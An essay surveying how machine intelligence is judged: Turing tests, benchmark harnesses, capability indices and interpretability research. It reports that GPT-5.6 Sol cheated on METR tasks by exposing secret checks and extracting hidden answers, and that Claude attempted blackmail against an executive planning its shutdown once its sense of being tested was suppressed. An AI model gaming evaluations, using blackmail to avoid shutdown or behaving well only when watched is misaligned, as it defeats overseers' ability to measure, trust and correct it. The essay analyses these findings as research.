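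This suggests that the difficulty Jones and Bergen found in 2025 may have been temporary. Their models failed to work out how to seem human without being given a persona, but a later model wrote suitable instructions when asked. The comparison isn't exact, since writing a prompt is easier than improvising a character during a conversation, and the language, judges and rules were all different. The later model's instructions were almost entirely about what to hide.

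Length has made surprisingly little difference in other studies too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online discussions from ones a language model had generated. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, and accuracy seemed to rise up to a certain length and then fall.

Machines have passed as human less often in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no spoken dialogue system convinced judges that it was human more than 38 per cent of the time in English or Chinese. Judges accepted real speakers as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, so they took real Chinese speakers for machines in almost a third of cases. Many of the systems tested were already old when the results came out, and newer ones may do better.

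### Other judges

Judges might fail to tell people from machines because the two write alike, or because the judges miss the differences. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Inverse Turing Bench* by giving machine judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. Each pair contained one conversation with a person and one with a machine. The original human judges had got 55 per cent of these pairs right. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, got 78 per cent right, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text, got 89 per cent.

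The persona also misled the language models. Opus's accuracy fell from 96 per cent when the machine had no persona to 59 per cent when it had one, while the human judges' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero did about equally well in both cases and did badly only with ELIZA, which Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general, because its makers trained it on the kind of text that language models produce.

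The machines with a persona therefore still differed from people in their choice of words, and GPTZero detected differences that people missed. Jones and Bergen call a machine that reaches 50 per cent in their game "indistinguishable" from a human, but this is true only for the judges they used. The newer language models may also have had an advantage as judges, because their training data may have included text by the older ones.

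These results also give French some support. He thought a careful interrogator could find differences below the level of ordinary conversation, and GPTZero found some. But he expected the differences to arise because a machine has not lived a human life. The results don't show that GPTZero's clues have anything to do with that, and the clues may only be habits of style.

### What a pass and a failure can tell us

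Passing the Turing test shows that certain judges could not reliably tell a model from certain people in a conversation of a certain kind and length. The model must also have some real abilities, since it has to understand questions well enough to give suitable answers and keep up a character for several minutes. This is worth knowing about a mind as unfamiliar as a language model, and it would have surprised most of the people who ran the earlier contests.

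A pass is much weaker evidence of abilities the judges didn't test. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges asked nothing difficult, so the results can't show whether GPT-4.5 could plan a journey or correct its own mistakes. Block's table is a reason not to infer from a pass that a machine thinks as people do, and Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument is a reason not to infer that it has feelings. Finding out how a machine produces its answers requires examining its internal workings.

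Failing a Turing test shows only that judges found a difference. GPT-4.5 failed without its persona and passed with it, although it had learned the same things. According to Segersven and Henttonen, earlier researchers used the imitation game to study groups of people and found that even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty passing as members of the Finnish majority. Their difficulty showed that the two groups had different experiences, not that one was less intelligent.

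We learn more from a machine's failure when we know what gave it away. In a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That is a limitation, at least for a machine meant to understand climbers. The same model would have failed for knowing too much if a judge had caught it because it could name every route on a mountain and give the height of each to the nearest metre.

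## What the test scores of AI systems show

Most tests of AI systems score the machine on its answers, and it doesn't have to seem human. Researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or puzzle games, and count how many it gets right. A machine that reaches the answers in its own way can still get full marks. But people wrote most of the tasks, chose how the machine has to answer and decided what help to allow. A low score may therefore come from the set-up, as it did when gibbons failed tests that used strings they could hardly pick up.

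### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the difference between what a system does (performance) and what it knows (competence). Psychologists who study infants have to consider this difference. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

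Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because its vocal tract can't make the sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. He uses the example of programs that label pictures, some of which confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". But such a program has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns like this and made them choose from a few of the program's labels, the people picked the program's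 answer more often than chance would predict.

Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a model of the human retina before feeding them to several programs. They then looked for changes to a picture of a cat that would make the programs classify it as a dog. The changes that worked looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Funke and colleagues re-examined a finding that people suddenly stop recognising an object when a cropped picture of it gets slightly too small, whereas programs get worse gradually. The earlier researchers had chosen crops that suited people. When Funke and colleagues used crops that suited the program, its accuracy fell just as suddenly.

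These experiments show that part of the apparent difference came from the tests themselves. They don't show that the programs see as we do, since the people who chose "crossword puzzle" presumably knew that they weren't looking at one. Firestone also describes nine programs that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than guessing when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. Poor human eyesight can't explain this difference, because people do the task better, and neither can the answer choices, because people and programs had the same two. He takes this as a sign of a deeper difference, at least for programs of that kind.

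Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models and describe two forms of anthropocentrism. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by measuring which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the second test, which doesn't require them to judge the grammar and report that judgement.

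Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Time to work also matters. One experimental model can go over a problem repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes but switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more passes, without any training in between.

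It can be hard to tell which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Language models did well at analogies between strings of letters, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. As with Macphail's hypothesis about animals, a defender of the models could always name another obstacle, so the best check is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score rises. If a model still failed when given a program to do the counting, Webb and colleagues' explanation would look much weaker.

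The second form of anthropocentrism, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model doesn't really have an ability if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. A model with a general method of addition can add, however odd the method looks to us, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table. Humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language, and models learn from human writing, which could be a reason to treat the human method as the standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point but not as a requirement, because then no evidence about a machine could count in its favour.

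### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how few actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra, a language model, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

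A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new state of the game, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls what the model can see of earlier turns. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed the record when it grew long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works on a problem before it acts.

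| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the harness made a large difference at every setting. Effort made a large difference only with the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has little left to work out before each action, while one that loses it has to interpret the game again each time.

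OpenAI, which makes Astra, had described this problem two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

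Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Sol scored 7.8 per cent on it and Astra scored 62.7, so these are the fair scores for measuring Astra's improvement over Sol. Astra's higher score of 99.9 shows what it can do with the kind of memory its makers designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage, like much other reporting, had compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9.

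The higher score also gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. A person who forgot her plan after every move would play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that she was slow to learn. However, ARC Prize thinks a machine with fully general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill.

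This disagreement rests on the question of where the mind being tested ends, which hardly arises for humans. A person's memory comes with the person, but engineers can give the same model different memories at different times, so each score belongs to a model and its harness together. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built a maze solver and a tool for predicting where guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players had nothing similar.

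The human standard also involves choices. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the standard is probably harder to meet than an ordinary player's performance. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. But the run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,350 attempts by people at ARC Prize's basic rate, so Astra was most likely much less cost-efficient than people.

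ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and many problems outside them have neither.

### How to score a machine that cheats

Even with a fair harness, testers must decide what to do with a machine that breaks the rules. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, and that the model may take much less or more.

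METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that would reveal the secret checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

An invented example shows why it matters how testers score cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above eight hours. If the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, the model succeeded three times out of six and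 its horizon is exactly eight hours.

Sol's actual results were much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model does the work as instructed, which an employer might want to know. But it is a poor measure of what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating.

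Counting the cheating as success has the opposite fault of crediting the system with programming skill it did not show. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, sometimes a lot, but not the same skill as writing the program the task asked for. The result is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the longest tasks take a person only about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

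Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated would be fair only if those tasks were otherwise like the rest. A model might cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining tasks would be easier. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which helps explain why the upper limit of the interval is more than a year of continuous work.

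METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. More runs of the same test would not have solved the problem. Clearer rules might help, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and so might better-hidden answers. Examiners can usually rely on human candidates to share their understanding of what counts as doing the task, but with a machine they may have to discover the loopholes in their rules one at a time.

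### One number for each model

These cases make single scores look unreliable, but models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

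This agreement is what allows Epoch to combine nearly 40 benchmarks into one number for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averaging wouldn't work, since models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that together best match the real scores.

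Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 per cent, one at 140 50 per cent, and one at 150 about 88 per cent. As with chess ratings, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both of their tests. Also as with chess ratings, only the differences between the capability and difficulty numbers matter.

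Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much is lost when a model's test scores are reduced to one number. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum accounted for about half the variation, far more than in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and all the large weights were positive. The comparable figure for human mental tests is about 40 per cent.

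The second component was much weaker, and barely distinguishable from chance. It was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at visual questions and difficult mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. The five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

These figures make the linear model of intelligence more plausible for language models than Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected it to be for machines in general. But part of the agreement between tests comes from mixing old models with new ones. If a school tested pupils aged five to fifteen, nearly every test would put them in roughly the same order, even if reading and arithmetic were unrelated among pupils of the same age. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations, since some of its tests cover models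 released over a six-year period. The principal component analysis also used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made the results look more consistent than they were.

Researchers disagree on how many factors underlie AI systems' test scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and predicting text) with another from the same year that found only one.

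### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that a company which improves it makes its model better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that all improve because customers want them all and companies pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become outstanding at advanced mathematics.

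Testing models on something unusual that no company had prepared them for would be a good way to decide whether they have one underlying ability or many that were trained separately. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. If there is one underlying ability, a high score on the index is a reason to expect good results on a new kind of task, but if companies trained each ability separately, the score is informative only about tasks like the ones they trained for.

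Neither explanation would justify putting other minds on the same scale. A statistical factor describes how the members of one group differ, and the models in Epoch's table are alike in many ways. They learn from much the same text, and their makers compete on much the same tests. AlphaGo, an earlier program, played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Scores in a table that included AlphaGo, a bat and an octopus would follow very different patterns, and nobody has shown that one number would summarise them.

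People and AI systems are also hard to rank on a single scale. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Yet on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games it scored 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's preferred settings, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Most of those testers could not have begun to solve the conjecture. Neither Sol nor the testers did better at both tasks, so which ranks higher depends on how much puzzle games count relative to mathematics.

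This gap soon closed, because Astra did better at the games than the typical human player. A weakness in one model is therefore poor evidence of what the next will be unable to do. But other gaps may remain, and some would be hard to predict from a person's pattern of abilities. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a 2025 study of medical tests in which models stayed accurate when researchers removed information that the questions depended on, but became unreliable after small changes that should not have mattered. If a doctor taking the test gave the right diagnosis without the scan it depended on, we would suspect that she had seen the answers.

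### The dispute in *Nature*

Early in 2026 the journal *Nature* published a Comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Chen and Danks work partly in philosophy, Belkin in data science and Bergen in linguistics. Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in many subjects, and for depth, meaning real skill in each. They argue roughly as follows:

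1. A generally intelligent being doesn't have to be perfect, know everything, think as humans do or surpass them, since no individual person meets all these conditions.
2. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
3. Language models can hold a conversation, and they also perform at expert level, for example by winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
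4. We credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so we should credit these models with it too.

The first step is a useful correction, because critics sometimes demand more of a machine than of any person. The last step is weaker. We can credit people with abilities on little evidence because we already know a lot about which human abilities tend to occur together. We have no such knowledge of a strange intelligence, in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, so it isn't unfair to ask for more tests.

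The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Like Schwitzgebel and Pober, he thinks behaviour is weaker evidence when it comes from something people designed to imitate that behaviour, and he gives artificial fruit as an example of imitation. He also appeals to a table of answers like Block's. Maudlin is right that a thing's origin affects what we can infer from its behaviour, but neither point explains how a real model solves new doctoral-level problems.

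Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the Comment confuses success on benchmarks with general intelligence. Companies can train models on problems very similar to those in the tests, and a model may reach the same answer as a person in a different way. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, and the models usually did not.

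Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to ask how models do outside familiar tests, but their appeal to history is weaker. They cite Legg and Hutter as setting the original standard for general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's measure counts only the rewards an agent receives, however it gets them. It therefore supports their demand for flexibility in new situations, but not their complaint about judging intelligence by behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list persistent goals among the things that language models lack. The Comment replies to that kind of objection by comparing models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when someone asked it a question. Such an oracle would surely be intelligent in some sense, but the dispute is about whether it would be generally intelligent.

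Other critics think the question needs to be clarified. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* insists that we settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

Daniel Story, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, points to a difficulty in the Comment's definition. Chen and his colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a human can do. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by saying that requiring a body is anthropocentric, and they mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move. But humans use their minds to catch balls and walk through crowds, so a definition based on human tasks seems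 to include these abilities. If Chen and his colleagues leave them out because an intelligent alien might not need them, they are no longer using the human range as their standard, and they have to say which tasks they are using instead and why.

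## What inspection of machine internals shows

Researchers can read every number inside an AI system while it works on an answer. They can also change some of those numbers and rerun the system from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with an octopus or an extraterrestrial. This should help when behaviour is ambiguous, for example in distinguishing a machine that works out its answers from one that looks them up in a table like Block's. But people can use it to find out what an unfamiliar mind is thinking only if they have or can learn the concepts that mind uses.

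### Finding a spider in a language model

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers. Its layers update the list one after another, and the last layer predicts the next token. An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that reliably goes with something, such as spiders or the past tense, and affects what the model does next. One pattern usually spreads over many numbers, and each number belongs to many patterns, so researchers can't find the representation of spiders by looking for a single number.

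Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show how to find one. The team works at Anthropic and studied its own model, Claude. They asked Claude to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8, although nobody had mentioned a spider. They then took three steps:

1. They located the spider with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it works out which pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token, either at once or later, on average over a thousand texts. The pattern for "spider" was active in the middle layers.
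2. They exchanged this pattern for the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity alone.
3. They let the model finish, and its most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

The last two steps matter because a pattern can accompany something without causing it. The light on a radio's dial comes on whenever the music does, but taking out the bulb doesn't stop the music. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the exchange on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new middle step 70 per cent of the time. Exchanging the middle steps took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to identify the animal before the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider pattern worked only because it contained a trace of the number 8.

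The answer alone could not have revealed this, since a model that had memorised the sentence would also output 8. Inspection can also show that a test measured something the testers didn't intend. In one invented scenario, Claude reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. Its good behaviour had depended partly on treating the scenario as a test.

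### Representations that nobody can name

The spider was easy to recognise because people already have the concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. They distinguish identifying a representation, which means being able to find it repeatedly and change it with the same effect each time, from interpreting it, which means saying what it is about. The spider example involved both, but a representation may be identified before it is interpreted, just as a geneticist may discover that damage to a gene causes deafness long before anyone knows what the gene normally does.

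If this is right, people could have good grounds for believing in a distinction they can't translate, which Davidson denied for whole languages. To show that there is room for such distinctions, Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument:

1. Any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction.
2. If there are infinitely many states, there are too many such divisions to put in a single endless list.
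3. People describe things with finite strings of symbols, and all of those would fit in a single endless list.
4. So some possible distinctions have no finite human description.

The proof is sound, but it applies to an idealised network. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, and someone could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and rely instead on the length of the list. Most such lists would be far too long to write down, just as an arbitrary rule for answering a hundred yes-or-no signals is too long for any brain to store.

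The length of these lists is weak evidence about minds. A tray of sand also has an enormous number of possible states, and more ways of dividing them than anyone could describe, but nobody thinks the sand uses concepts beyond our grasp. Nearly all the divisions are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and count something as a representation only if the model uses it in a stable way.

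That restriction removes most of the argument's force. A trained network is a finite list of settings and a finite program for applying them, so the part of the network that computes a distinction is a finite description of it. No real network could use a distinction that has no finite description. There may still be no description that a person can understand, but counting can't settle that. Pierucci and colleagues call it an empirical question whether trained models contain xeno-representations, and they don't claim to have found one.

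A more persuasive objection concerns method. Most researchers start with a human idea, such as deception or refusal, look for a pattern that matches it, and then report that the model is full of human ideas. Even when an algorithm finds the patterns without labels, researchers tend to judge its success by whether people can name the results. These methods can miss patterns that match no human idea, so their results don't show that a model contains only human ideas.

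Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for any pattern that recurs and has specific effects before asking what it means. They imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch in a computer program. People might call it "violated expectation", but the model might be using something more exact. A pattern would count as a candidate if it stayed stable while every attempt to label it was weak or inconsistent.

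The last condition is hard to use as proof, because failing to label something today, as the scientists in *Solaris* do, doesn't show that nobody ever will. The phrase "no adequate concept" is also ambiguous. People may lack a concept because nobody has taught it to them yet, as when a student hasn't learned what a derivative is, or because human minds could never form it, as a dog could never form that one. McGinn calls this second case cognitive closure.

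### Learning from mislabelled pictures

The best-known evidence that machines use patterns people miss comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the strange errors of these programs to "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict what a picture shows but that a very small change to the picture can reverse.

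In one experiment, the team altered photographs slightly until a trained classifier gave them a different label. The classifier might now label a picture of a dog "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. The team then gave each altered picture the classifier's new label, so the labels looked wrong to people. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

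A person taught from such a collection would learn nothing useful, or learn to call dogs cats. The new classifier still labelled many of the ordinary photographs correctly. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about cats, since nothing else in the pictures could have taught the classifier what a cat looks like.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the collection. In one, only the hidden patterns predicted the labels. In the other, the visible shapes also predicted them, but misleadingly, as if every dog were labeled "cat". The program could still learn the hidden patterns from the second version. The team also made a collection designed to keep only the robust features, and classifiers trained on it in the usual way were harder to fool.

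The 2026 paper describes "adversarial bugs", altered pictures that fool a classifier without using any of these predictive patterns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel took the 2019 result to mean that classifiers reason sensibly in an alien way when they make absurd mistakes. That may be true of some of the mistakes, but others are apparently just faults.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that people don't notice the hidden patterns, which is a weaker claim than their description of the patterns as incomprehensible to humans. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can measure it and explain what it is. The patterns might be very faint textures that anyone could understand with the right instrument. For now they are a good example of identification without much interpretation, because researchers can add them, remove them and train a program on them without being able to say what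 they are.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Trying to teach people an unfamiliar concept is a better way to find out whether it is beyond them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's activity, although it had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that human players did not already have.

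Researchers searched AlphaZero's internals for patterns that separated the line of play it preferred from a worse one, and then applied two filters to these candidate concepts. First, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions in which a concept was especially strong, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the right moves in other positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and it removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

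Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each, in three rounds. In the first round they had no help. In the second they saw AlphaZero's moves after giving their own answers, and in the third they worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts, again without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
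|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player solved just one more than before. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. A comparison with equally strong players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves would have shown how much.

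A player can match a move without grasping the concept behind it, since two players can make the same move for different reasons. Three of the four players found at least a quarter of the moves before they had any help, so either some of the concepts were not entirely new to them or familiar reasoning sometimes led to the same move. At least one concept doesn't seem to have been learned at all.

The study is still good evidence that people can sometimes learn things by inspecting a machine's internals that they had not learned from centuries of play. It can't show how often, because the first filter removed almost every pattern that another program had failed to learn. Some of the discarded patterns may have been noise, and others may have needed more or better examples. A few might be too hard for human players to learn, but nobody tried to teach players the discarded patterns.

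### Whether different models end up alike

If capable minds tended to form the same concepts whatever their architecture, people would have more reason to expect common ground with an unfamiliar mind. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed something like this for AI systems. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text, because both are approaching the same statistical model of the world.

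Researchers compare two models by looking at which things each one treats as similar, because the models store information in different lists of numbers that can't be compared directly. Suppose one model puts a sparrow 1 unit from a robin, 2 from a penguin and 10 from a bicycle, while another puts it 3, 4 and 5 units from them. Both models rank the three in the same order of closeness to a sparrow, but the distances differ.

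Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores tend to rise simply because networks get deeper or wider. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a sparrow might be paired with the other's representation of a bicycle. They then measured how much similarity remained by chance and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Agreement on which items are near neighbours survived, even between models trained on pictures and models trained on text, but agreement on the distances between nearby items did not.

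Researchers have since drawn different conclusions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but acknowledges that there is no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the agreement may be spurious correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others both in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

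Even if models converged completely, people might not be able to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues observe that two models could share a distinction that no human makes. The models in these comparisons also learned largely from human text and photographs, so they may all place sparrows near robins partly because people consider the two birds similar. An intelligence that developed without any human material would be a much better test of convergence.

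### What a model can put into words

Another way to judge how foreign a model is inside would be to measure how much of its activity corresponds to anything it could say. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues find with their lens make up what they call the J-space. About 25 of these patterns are active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

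The J-space holds a small part of the pattern for a concept, but that part has a large influence on what Claude reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held 6 or 7 per cent of its variation, and the remainder. When they replaced only the J-space part with that of another concept, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced only the remainder, this happened in 5 per cent.

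The rest of the activity also affects the output. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently could write Spanish without the pattern it used to answer questions about the language.

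Much of the nine-tenths of the model's activity that lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. People have good concepts for these, so not all of it is alien. Humans can't report most of their own processing either. A fluent speaker can put adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule, but a linguist can work it out and explain it to her.

The lens would also be poorly suited to finding a xeno-representation. It translates everything into tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept with no name can only appear as a jumble. Gurnee and colleagues find some readings they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content they don't recognise. Those readings would be a sensible place to start the kind of search Pierucci and colleagues want.

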